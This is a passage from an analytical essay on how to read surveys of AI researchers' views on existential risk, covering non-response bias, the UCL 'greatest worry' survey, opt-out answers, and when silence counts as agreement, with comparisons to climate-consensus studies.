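Interest in the subject may matter less than expected, since the median in 2023 was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about it. It is also unclear whether the people most eager to reply are the most worried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers may expect rapid progress and large benefits, and could give severe outcomes either a higher or a lower probability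 than their colleagues do.

Comparisons between groups suggest that non-response caused small errors in both directions. In 2023, AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and those who replied gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them would raise the result. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. Even if no woman had given 10% or more, correcting for their lower response rate would reduce the share of researchers who did only from 51% to 49%. These comparisons can't detect a difference in response rates between worried and unworried people of the same background.

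An audience that chose to attend an event about AI risk gives some idea of the effect of strong self-selection. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%, about three times the 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, but also to differences in the wording, the population and the date. AI Impacts' respondents clearly aren't as self-selected as that audience, but this doesn't rule out a ratio of two or three.

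On this evidence, a ratio between one and two seems more likely than three, which would put the worried share between a third and a half. This is a judgement about people who did not respond, and better data could overturn it. AI Impacts could compare people who replied to the first invitation with those who needed several reminders. The second group should be large, because reminders roughly doubled the response rate in 2022. If its members were much less worried than the first group, the people who never replied probably would be too.

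Grace proposes a more direct test in which some people are paid much more than $50. If a larger payment persuaded half of a random group to reply, the bounds for that group would be 50 points apart instead of 90. The group's answers would also show whether the 51% changes when people who normally ignore the survey take part.

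## The UCL survey: AI researchers who did not mention extinction

A University College London (UCL) survey seems to contradict the AI Impacts result. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, which the team describes as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. A few months later, half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave extinction or a similarly severe outcome at least a 10% chance. The other 97% of the UCL respondents gave other answers, so the dispute is over what it means that they did not mention extinction.

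### Two response rates for one survey

The UCL team collected names from papers posted on the preprint website arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related subject categories. It sent the invited authors two reminders and offered no payment.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
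| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Wrote a reply about their greatest worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, using a standard definition that counts partly completed surveys. Katja Grace gives 4% in the AI Impacts FAQ, which matches the 4,260 people in the analysis. Both figures are correct, but Grace compares this 4% with 15% for her own 2023 survey, a figure that includes everyone who entered any answer. It is fairer to compare the 14% who reached the last question of her survey with UCL's 5.3%.

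Grace also objects that the team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts published her FAQ in October 2025, when she had only the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). According to the 2026 paper, the team kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. Survey software can send people who refuse consent straight to the end and record them as finished. If that happened here, many of the 1,058 excluded people never saw the questions, and Grace's 4% is close to the true completion rate.

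By either count, more than nine in ten of the invited researchers did not take part. Applying the 3% to all AI researchers therefore requires the same assumption about non-respondents as applying AI Impacts' 51%, and anyone who rejects the 51% because of its response rate should reject the 3% too. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose to answer are unlikely to represent AI researchers perfectly.

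The answers are also fairly old. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the team ran the survey before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, came out. The paper reporting the 3% appeared in March 2026, about 20 months after the survey closed.

### What the 3% counts

The question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team coded all 3,718 replies by hand after trying topic-modelling software, which did not help. One researcher's first pass through a tenth of the replies produced 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 codes and gave each reply up to three. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges that the codes depend on subjective judgement. The team doesn't report how often two coders agreed, which Cook and colleagues did report for their abstracts.

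The existential risk code covers 3.4% of the replies, or about 126 people. Several other codes are close to it in meaning.

| Code | Share of replies | Approximate number | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 149 | We use AI for important decisions without knowing that it is aligned with our interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 | Rogue AI takes over and humans go extinct |
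| Advanced AI | 2.0% | 74 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most interesting worry |
| Safety | 1.6% | 59 | AGI is approaching and we are not ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | 37 | People eventually lose power as AI becomes more capable and general |
| Nothing | 1.4% | 52 | It is just software |

The disempowerment example is close to one of the outcomes in AI Impacts' question, but the 3% doesn't include it. The alignment example, however, could refer to a bank's lending software, so adding the first five codes together would include some people who don't have a catastrophe in mind.

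It would also count some people more than once. The percentages for all the codes add up to about 137%, so the average reply has nearly 1.4 codes. O'Donovan and colleagues report the overlap for one group of codes. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, but together they cover nearly 25% of the replies. The first five codes in the table add up to 12.0%, but they would cover only 4.0% of the replies if every reply with one of the smaller codes also had the largest.

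Karanam says that existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns, but that ranking depends on how finely the coders divided the subject. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, and the five codes near existential risk might overtake it if the team merged them. If the team also merged the four codes about use, those would come first again with nearly 25%. The paper's main conclusion about priorities therefore holds under a different grouping. However, Karanam says that few people who wrote about misuse specified what kind, and some may have been thinking of biological weapons.

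Another 542 respondents left the question blank. If none of them would have named existential risk, the share among all 4,260 is 3.0%. If all of them would have, it is 15.7%. The higher figure is hard to believe, because someone whose greatest worry is extinction would probably have said so. Some of the blanks may come from people with no worries, who would have been coded as "nothing" with 1.4% of respondents if they had answered. A further 1.5% gave replies such as "No", which the team coded as not answering the question, although some may have meant that nothing worried them.

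### From "most worried" to "worried"

O'Donovan and colleagues accurately write in their abstract that 3% of AI researchers "prioritise" existential risks. Karanam's article says that 3% were "most worried" about them, but its title suggests that researchers are not "concerned". Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, an article on a website about AI, omits "most" from its headline, though its subheading refers to researchers' "top concern". It later states as fact that most researchers aren't worried about existential risk.

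The 2026 paper contains a milder version of the same mistake. O'Donovan and colleagues write that women are much more likely than men to worry about bias, and give figures of 8% and 4%. Those are the shares who named bias when asked for one thing, and at least some of the other 92% of women who answered probably worry about bias too.

Other answers in the same survey show how much difference the word "most" makes. The team also gave respondents a list of ways AI could negatively affect people's lives and let them choose more than one. Tech Brew reports the percentages for the three most popular choices, which can be compared with the closest codes from the open question.

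| Choice on the list | Chose it from the list | Closest code | Named it unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77% | Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Use of data without consent | 65% | Privacy | 4.0% |
| Cybercrime | 59% | Fraud; security | 0.9%; 1.2% |

The comparison is rough because the wording and categories differ, but nearly nine times as many people chose misinformation from the list as named it themselves, and about 16 times as many chose data use. A headline saying that only 9% of AI researchers worry about misinformation would have been wrong, yet it would have followed the same reasoning as the headline about the apocalypse. These ratios vary too much to convert the 3.4% into a share who see extinction as a danger. Applying them would give anything from 30% to over 90%.

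Reading the 97% as unworried about extinction repeats the error of treating a climate abstract with no position as a rejection of human-caused warming. However, nobody had asked researchers writing about ice thickness what causes warming, whereas the UCL team did ask respondents about their worries. Not mentioning extinction is therefore evidence that something else worried the respondent more. It isn't evidence that the respondent thinks extinction unlikely, because the survey asked for only one thing.

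Excluding respondents who stated no position would be no better here. If we count the 126 people who named existential risk as agreeing that it is a concern, the 52 who said nothing worries them as disagreeing, and everyone else as having no position, then 71% of those with a position agree. That figure is not credible, because it leaves out most of the people who reject the concern. Few of them would answer a question about their greatest worry by listing something that doesn't worry them. One respondent did, writing that the problem was not superintelligent AI going rogue but people using much stupider AI for their own benefit. The team coded that reply as malicious use.

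O'Donovan and colleagues also infer from the replies that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. But 51% of respondents agreed elsewhere in the survey that AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed, which gives reason to doubt that inference. The survey did not define AGI, and someone can expect it without expecting superintelligence. Still, many of the people who named misinformation or job losses must also have thought that AGI was coming. About 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

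### The case for an open question

O'Donovan and colleagues had good reasons not to ask for a probability. They argue that such questions treat researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Someone who has never thought about extinction can still type a number when a survey asks for one. An open question lets respondents choose the subject, so their answers show what is on their minds.

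Some recipients of the AI Impacts survey make a similar complaint. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part. He told Scientific American that the survey emphasised speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague ideas draw attention away from more urgent problems.

Some evidence suggests that the form of a question can greatly change the answer. Grace describes a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their own answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given under different prompting.

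Grace replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed this effect only once. She adds that someone who means one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many of her respondents gave far higher numbers. This is a convincing reply to the suggestion that people typed 5% when they meant practically zero, but a less convincing one to O'Donovan and colleagues, because a respondent can sincerely choose 5% or 10% without having had an opinion before seeing the question.

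The AI Impacts survey also asks about risks other than extinction. In 2023, half of the respondents got a question about everyday risks, including misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Grace also told Scientific American that at least one survey should measure whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. An open question about respondents' single greatest worry can't measure that.

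### One researcher in both surveys

A researcher who works on image recognition might take part in both surveys. AI Impacts asks her how likely AI is to cause extinction or a similar catastrophe, and she answers 10%. UCL asks what one thing most worries her, and she writes that fake videos will influence elections. Her answers are consistent because she thinks a catastrophe is possible but unlikely, while fake videos are already circulating. AI Impacts would count her in its 51%, and O'Donovan and colleagues would count her in the 8.8% who named misinformation and not in the 3.4% who named existential risk.

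Both figures can be right only if many researchers resemble her. If 51% of the UCL respondents would also have given a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, then at most about one in 15 of them named existential risk as their greatest worry. That is in line with the other answers. By the same rough comparison as before, about one in nine of those who chose misinformation from the list named it unprompted, as did about one in 16 of those who chose data use. A sceptic could reply that extinction is far worse than misinformation, so people who take it seriously should be more likely to put it first. If two thirds of them did, only about 5% of the respondents would take it seriously. The 3.4% is compatible with either account.

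Other results show that people like the imagined researcher exist. According to DailyAI, a news website, over 70% of respondents in AI Impacts' 2023 survey were worried about deepfakes and the manipulation of public opinion. In the same survey, at least half gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of 5% or more. These shares add up to at least 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have held both views. The small Cybernews poll of October 2026 had a similar result. Playtech reports that 64% of its respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet most saw the main dangers in how people use AI and in its effects on society.

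One UCL result is harder to reconcile with the 51%. When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% of respondents said the benefits were greater or the two were about equal. If half of these researchers would also give a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, then at least 37% of them hold both views. Some people do combine such views. In the Cybernews poll, 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, so at least 12% of respondents were hopeful about AI and also found a major risk plausible.

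Some of them may expect AI to cure diseases and think the risk is worth taking. Others may have typed 10% without considering what it meant, and O'Donovan and colleagues' criticism of probability questions is right in their case. AI Impacts would still have reported their answers accurately, but those answers would be weak evidence of how much the danger worries them.

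## What AI researchers with no settled view say when asked

A researcher who gives catastrophe a 10% chance in a survey may have thought about the question for years or may be considering it for the first time. When climate abstracts stated no position, Cook and colleagues could ask the authors to rate their full papers. The nearest equivalent for AI is to ask researchers who have hardly thought about catastrophic risk how likely they find it, as AI Impacts did in 2023. The comparison is loose because the climate authors were describing papers they had already written, while an AI researcher with no settled view has to come up with an answer during the survey.

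### Answers by amount of prior thought

AI Impacts asked its respondents how much thought they had given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". AI Impacts lists the five possible answers in its FAQ, each with an example:

- Very little: the respondent can't remember thinking about it.
- A little: it has come up in conversation a few times.
- A moderate amount: the respondent reads something about it now and again.
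- A lot: "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic."
- A great deal: it has been a particular interest.

Respondents who chose one of the first two answers gave a median chance of 5% to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Katja Grace concludes that people drawn to the survey by fear of AI cannot account for the 5%, since the median is the same without the respondents who had given the subject even moderate thought. The median was 9% among those who chose one of the last two answers.

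A second comparison, in an appendix to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, seems to show a much larger difference. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Of the 621 who had thought little, 34% gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 71% of the 1,113 who had thought a lot.

The 71% figure can't be right. The same appendix gives that group's median for extremely bad outcomes as 5%, so at most half of its members can have answered more than 5%. Across all 2,704 people who answered the question, 38% gave at least 10%. If 71% of the largest group had done so, only about 3% of those who had given the subject moderate thought could have done the same, far fewer than in either of the other groups.

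The most likely explanation is that two figures in the table were swapped. Switching the 71% with the 41% beside it removes every conflict, if "more than 10%" means "at least 10%".

| | Thought little | Thought a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 9% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
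| Gave an extremely good outcome at least 10%, as published | 68% | 41% |
| The same, after the swap | 68% | 71% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10%, as published | 34% | 71% |
| The same, after the swap | 34% | 41% |

After the swap, about 37% of the middle group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. That share falls between those of the other two groups, as one would expect. The correction is an inference, but the published figures are impossible.

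On the corrected figures, people who had thought a lot about the subject were seven percentage points more likely to put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. With groups of this size, the true difference is probably between 2 and 12 points. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried or, as the paper warns, worried people may think about it more.

The low-thought group also gives a rough idea of what the people who never replied might say. In 2023, 15% of those invited took part. If everyone else would have answered as the low-thought respondents did, then the share of all invited researchers who give an extremely bad outcome at least 10% is

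(0.15 × 38%) + (0.85 × 34%) = 35%

So on this assumption, non-response inflated the result by only about three points. But the respondents who had thought little about the issue still chose to take a 15-minute survey about the future of AI, and people who ignored the invitation may be even less worried. The estimate is also from 2023. By December 2024 the median for the whole sample had doubled to 10%, so the 5% among those who had thought little about the issue may be out of date too.

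### Whether a number given on request is a position

Only about 41% of respondents said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", and the example for "a lot" is the one that mentions having views of one's own. The other 59% still gave probabilities. The examples were only illustrations, so some people who chose "a moderate amount" surely had opinions, but a strict reader could treat all 59% as having stated no position. The three familiar treatments would then give quite different results for extremely bad outcomes. If the 59% are set aside, 41% of the remaining respondents see at least a 10% chance of such outcomes. Counting every answer as a position gives 38%. Keeping the 59% in the denominator without counting their answers gives 17%.

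Since the 1960s, survey researchers have studied how people with no settled view answer questions. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, the overall division of opinion hardly changed, but many individuals switched sides. Converse found that the pattern on one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, was consistent with a small group holding firm opinions and a much larger group answering more or less at random.

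Converse's result weakens one argument for taking the AI probabilities at face value, which is that they have stayed steady. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer to AI Impacts' general question about extinction was 5%, and the middle half of the answers covered a range of 19 points. Firm opinions would produce this stability, but the totals for Converse's respondents also stayed steady while individuals changed their answers. To tell whether the researchers' opinions are firm, AI Impacts would have to ask the same people the same question twice, a few months apart.

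In *Public Opinion and Public Ignorance* (1980), the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about proposed laws so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them. Most people admitted that they didn't know, but a substantial minority gave an opinion. These people guessed from a law's name what it might do and based their answer on that guess.

AI researchers who have never considered extinction still have some basis for an answer. They know how AI systems work, and by October 2023 they had almost certainly seen news about the subject. Their answers also don't look random. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the five long-run outcomes median chances of 10%, 30%, 20%, 12% and 5%, from extremely good to extremely bad. They considered the extremes less likely than the outcomes in between, whereas someone with no idea might give each outcome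 20%. A first reaction like this contains some information, although a different wording might easily have produced another one.

Other parts of the survey show how much the wording can matter. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines will be able to take over every occupation. These should happen at about the same time, but according to Portfolio, the December 2024 respondents gave the first an even chance of happening by 2042 and the second by 2098. In 2023 the expected wait for the first was 17 years when AI Impacts named a probability and asked for a date, and 34 years when it named a date and asked for a probability. In addition, 196 people gave at least one impossible set of answers, in which an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one.

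These mistakes concern dates, and people with firm views on the danger of AI may have no idea when it will arrive. The mistakes still show that respondents will give precise numbers without a worked-out forecast. AI Impacts could check whether wording has a smaller effect on respondents who have thought a lot about the subject. If it does, answers from those who have thought less about it deserve less weight.

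A respondent can also give a plausible figure without having a prior opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of asking 241 language models AI Impacts' general question five times each. The resulting 10% figure matches the median among AI researchers in 2024. The models' training text presumably includes much debate about AI risk, and perhaps the surveys themselves. A researcher who has only seen the headlines could likewise repeat a number from them. But the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 gave answers ranging from 0% to 100%, so they were not all repeating the same number.

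Researchers may also give a sincere probability without being very concerned. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents to what extent people's worries about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. In the same survey, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so at least about one in eight respondents must have held both views. They may think the public worries about the wrong dangers, or they may have entered 5% because the survey asked for a number and 0% seemed too confident.

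Karger and colleagues found that people give far lower probabilities of extinction after seeing the odds of rare events. Grace also argues in reply that anyone who has thought about AI risk for long will have come across such comparisons. If the comparisons revealed what people really believe, the respondents who had thought most about AI risk should have given much lower probabilities, but they gave slightly higher ones. This is decent evidence that further thought wouldn't make most of the 5% answers fall sharply, though it is weakened by the fact that worried people are also more likely to keep thinking about the subject.

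An answer made up on the spot is good enough evidence that AI researchers don't dismiss the danger when asked about it, because that claim is about how people respond. It is much weaker evidence that half the field is worried, which most readers will take to mean that these researchers were worried before they were surveyed.

### Surveys that let people decline to answer

AI Impacts' question about extinction asks for a probability and mentions no other kind of answer. Few respondents skipped it, but we can't infer much from that about how many already had an opinion, because a researcher without one could enter a number as easily as leave the answer blank.

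In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Schuman and Presser found that explicitly offering "no opinion" as an answer often raised the share of people without an opinion by around 20 percentage points, but usually changed the split among the rest very little. Similarly, in the AI Impacts data, dropping everyone who had thought less than "a lot" moves the share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance only from 38% to 41%. In both cases, the treatment of people without firm opinions greatly affects how many appear to have a view but has little effect on which view is more common.

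One survey of AI researchers did let respondents decline to take a position. The NLP Community Metasurvey, published by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues as *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), covered people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It asked whether they agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or weakly, or say that they were insufficiently informed, that the question was ill-posed or that they preferred not to say. The published figure for agreement was 36%.

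The effect of the opt-out answers on that figure depends on how many people chose them. Suppose one respondent in ten did. If the 36% is a share of the people who took a side, then 32% of all respondents agreed. If it is a share of all respondents, then 40% of those who took a side agreed. Agreement is a minority view either way. Even in the second case, more than a quarter of respondents would have to opt out for agreement to reach half of the rest.

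The three opt-outs also need different treatment. "Insufficiently informed" resembles "I do not know" in the PBL climate survey, and someone measuring informed opinion could reasonably leave it out. A person who calls the question ill-posed has considered it and objects to it, perhaps because "plausible" is vague or because an AI system's decisions are hard to separate from those of the people who deploy it. Leaving out this answer hides a criticism of the claim. Someone who prefers not to say may well have a firm view, but we can't tell what it is.

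The Metasurvey's 36% is hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey of the same year, in which 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. One would expect more agreement in the Metasurvey, because a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war is less extreme than extinction and can be plausible even if its probability is well below 10%. Part of the explanation may be that the Metasurvey covered only catastrophes this century that result from an AI system's own decisions, which excludes, for example, people using AI to build a weapon. The two surveys also reached different researchers, and both had self-selected respondents.

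The form of the answer probably matters too. A researcher who finds the idea far-fetched can disagree that it is plausible but, when asked for a probability, might say 5% or even 10% to avoid sounding certain. It isn't obvious which answer better reflects the researcher's view. Both surveys predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they are better evidence of how the form of a question affects answers than of what researchers believe now.

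### Familiarity with the arguments and concern

Some researchers have no settled view because they haven't come across the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether people more familiar with AI safety ideas are also more concerned about catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses, about 10%. Respondents rated how well they knew several terms and how much they agreed with nine statements.

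A third of respondents had at most heard of "the AI alignment problem", and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping itself running. Even so, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 40% must therefore have agreed while knowing little or nothing about instrumental convergence, at least by that name.

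Familiarity with a term is an imperfect measure of exposure to the idea behind it. Slightly more than half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" means. Some of them had evidently encountered the idea without the term or worked it out themselves.

Field reports that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The evidence for this is fairly weak. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Agreement that researchers should be concerned did not correlate significantly with familiarity with any of the safety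 terms.

A few people may be responsible for much of the −0.23. Field also recruited AI safety researchers, most of them through the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They know the vocabulary because it belongs to their job, and they presumably chose the job because they take the risk seriously. The published averages imply that seven of them rated the statement about overstated risks, out of roughly 80 people. On a scale from 1 to 5 their average agreement was 1.57, about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is a guess, their contribution to the correlation would be

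0.08 × 1.5 × (−1.4) ≈ −0.17

where 0.08 is their share of the group multiplied by the share of everyone else. Among the other researchers, there might then be hardly any link between familiarity and concern. Field could settle this by repeating the calculation without the safety researchers.

That would also bring Field's results closer to those of AI Impacts, where respondents who had thought little about the subject were almost as worried as the rest. The remaining difference may come from who took part. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and sceptics less likely. AI Impacts had a far larger sample, a vague invitation and a $50 payment, so its comparison deserves more weight. It also asked how much respondents had thought about the subject in general, and a person can think a good deal about smarter-than-human machines without reading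 any of the safety literature.

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. These answers are compatible, because someone can think a danger is both real and exaggerated. But a report that quoted only one of the statements could make the same people look worried or dismissive, depending on which one it quoted.

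Field also tried to change respondents' minds. Each read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. If most respondents had been making up their answers on the spot, one might expect a new argument to affect them more.

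Field takes the result as a sign of stable worldviews, but there are other explanations. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. People may also repeat an answer they gave a few minutes earlier to be consistent, even if they had no opinion before the survey.

The nine statements come from interviews that Vael Gates held with 97 AI researchers in 2022. Gates presented standard arguments for existential risk from AI and asked the researchers for their reactions. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts. These included the claims that human-level AI is too far away to worry about and that people can always turn a system off. In Field's own survey, 42% agreed with the first claim and 35% with the second.

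Unlike a survey question that asks for a percentage, an interview gives a researcher with no settled view time to form one and explain it. The resulting opinion is better considered, but the researcher has formed it just after hearing the case for concern. Gates's interviews are therefore a good source on why researchers accept or reject the arguments, but they don't reliably show how many were worried beforehand.

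## When silence is evidence of agreement

An interviewer can ask a silent researcher for an opinion. Someone who has only a pile of abstracts must decide what to infer from the silence. Powell infers agreement, while some readers of the AI surveys infer a lack of concern. Which inference is sound depends on how often people with each opinion stay silent:

odds of agreement after silence = odds before × P(silent if agrees) / P(silent if disagrees)

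Statisticians call the fraction at the end the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 makes silence evidence of agreement, and a ratio below 1 makes it evidence of disagreement. The ratio is large only if people who disagree would probably have spoken and people who agree would probably have stayed silent.

Suppose an organisation emails a draft text to its members and adopts it unless someone objects by Friday. Each member is equally likely to agree or disagree with the text, and 90% of those who agree would stay silent, compared with 10% of those who disagree. Silence is then 9 times as likely from a member who agrees, so a silent member has a 90% chance of agreeing. Now suppose that half the members, regardless of their views, never open the email, and that the rest are as willing to object as before. The silence rates rise to 95% and 55%, so the ratio falls to 1.7 and a silent member's chance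 of agreeing falls to 63%.

The three ways of treating silent papers each assume a different ratio of the rate of silence among those who agree to the rate among those who disagree. Setting silent papers aside assumes the rates are equal, so the ratio is 1. Counting them as agreement assumes that nobody who disagrees stays silent, which makes the ratio infinite. Counting them as not agreeing assumes that nobody who agrees stays silent, which makes it zero.

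The formula leaves out people with no view. They are silent almost by definition, so silence is always better evidence of having no view than of having either opinion.

### Silence in conversation

Philosophers have debated a similar inference from silence in everyday conversation. Sanford Goldberg defends it in his book *Conversational Pressure* (2020). *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) illustrates Goldberg's view with two fans of the band Queen. Charly says the band's best-selling single was "Killer Queen". Burcu knows it was "Bohemian Rhapsody" but stays silent. Goldberg thinks Charly is entitled to assume that Burcu has not rejected the claim, because conversation is cooperative and silent disagreement misleads the other person. This entitlement does not apply if speaking up would be burdensome or improper, if the matter is trivial, or if the exchange isn't really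 a conversation.

That last exception covers nearly every paper in a literature count. A researcher writing a study of polar ice is not responding to someone's claim that people cause global warming, so even on Goldberg's view, we can't presume that the researcher's silence means agreement. His principle better fits people responding to a particular text, such as the contributors to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report, who could have withdrawn if they rejected its conclusions.

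Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, rejects the presumption for conversations too. Some people save their objections for occasions when others will listen, and some lack the standing to object. Temperament or culture discourages others. Silence also has many functions besides assent, and often a person is just tired or busy. These reasons affect the likelihood ratio differently. Tired people stay silent whether or not they agree, so tiredness moves the ratio towards 1. Fear of a powerful colleague mainly silences people who disagree with that colleague, and can push the ratio below 1 if others speak up to show support. Lackey adds that an observer usually cannot tell which reason applies.

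Goldberg treats such cases as exceptions to the default, but Lackey replies that exceptions should be unusual and these are ordinary. In a chapter called *Silence Misinterpreted*, Goldberg accepts that silence under oppression typically reflects many things other than acceptance, but he keeps the presumption, partly because it helps explain what is wrong with silencing people. He could be right about that, but it may not help anyone count opinions, because Charly may be entitled to assume that Burcu agrees and still be mistaken.

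Klieber's alternative, judging silences case by case, is more useful for counting. *Silence, Dissent and Common Ground* (2021) makes the related proposal that people first judge how cooperative a setting is, then interpret deliberate silence as assent, suspended judgement or dissent. In *Eloquent Silences*, Tanesini gives the example of a political dissident who refuses to name other activists under interrogation. Thomas Dietterich's refusal to take the AI Impacts survey was closer to the dissident's silence than to Burcu's.

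In *The Duty to Object* (2020), Lackey also argues that a person's duty to object shrinks when others are already objecting and becomes pressing when nobody is. The duty grows with authority, because a senior person's objection has more effect and carries less risk. If people roughly follow these duties, silence is better evidence of agreement in a field where nobody objects than in one with a few vocal critics, because other doubters can leave the objecting to those critics. A tenured professor's silence is also better evidence of agreement than a junior colleague's.

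But people often don't do what they ought to. Goldberg supports his view with Martin Luther King's remark that there comes a time when silence is betrayal. Lackey points out that King was urging Americans to speak out against the Vietnam War, which he would not have needed to do if people who disagreed usually said so.

### The ratio for climate abstracts

One reason to count a paper that states no position as agreement is that its author may be relying on the claim. The physicist Ted Bunn notes in *How strong is the scientific consensus on climate change?* that physics abstracts almost never state that quantum mechanics is a good theory. Powell asks whether some 60,000 scientists would spend their time and resources on a theory that is probably false.

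Both arguments assume that the silent papers depend on human-caused warming, but the counts by subject suggest that many do not. Papers on cutting emissions depend on it most, because there would be little point in cutting emissions that didn't warm the planet. Their abstracts are also silent least often, 43% of the time in Cook and colleagues' data and 16% in Lynas and colleagues'. Papers on past climates usually don't need it, and 78% and 94% of their abstracts are silent in the same two datasets, respectively. Authors tend to state or imply the claim when they need it, so the silent papers are disproportionately ones that depend little on the cause of warming.

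Powell also points out that anyone who refuted human-caused warming would become famous, but most people who write about climate change study topics that could never produce a refutation.

The extra warmth of cities can distort temperature records, so an urban heat researcher who doubted human-caused warming would have had an obvious chance to say so. *Ninety-Nine Percent?* counts 18 abstracts on urban heat among the 3,000 that Lynas and colleagues sampled. Five endorsed human-caused warming, 13 took no position and none rejected it. The 13 that took no position are slightly better evidence of acceptance than 13 about fisheries would be, but they are still weak evidence, because many people study urban heat without any interest in the global record.

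The critics worry instead that dissenters soften their abstracts to get past referees. They also suggest that authors may leave out awkward statements to help a good cause, much as volunteers in psychology experiments sometimes behave as they think the experimenter hopes they will. Either motive would make dissenters more likely to be silent.

We can measure how often abstracts don't state a paper's position by comparing them with the authors' ratings that Cook and colleagues collected. Authors rated 1,342 papers as endorsing human-caused warming in the full text, but the raters had found no position, or only uncertainty, in 722 of those abstracts (53.8%). Authors rated 39 papers as rejecting it, and the raters had found no position, or only uncertainty, in 20 of those abstracts (51.3%).

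likelihood ratio = 0.538 / 0.513 = 1.05

Papers that rejected the consensus were silent in the abstract almost exactly as often as papers that endorsed it. Because there were only 39 rejections, the true ratio of the endorsing papers' silence rate to the rejecting papers' rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.4. Even 1.4 is far too low to support Powell's method, which works only if dissenters are very rarely silent.

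A silent abstract is thus almost no evidence of whether the full paper endorses or rejects human-caused warming. If the paper does take a position, we can still expect it to endorse, because about 97% of papers with a position do. Setting the silent abstracts aside assumes a ratio of 1, which is close enough to explain why it worked so well in 2013.

The calculation relies on the 14% of authors who replied, and it covers only papers that take a position somewhere in the text.

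### Consensus from citation networks

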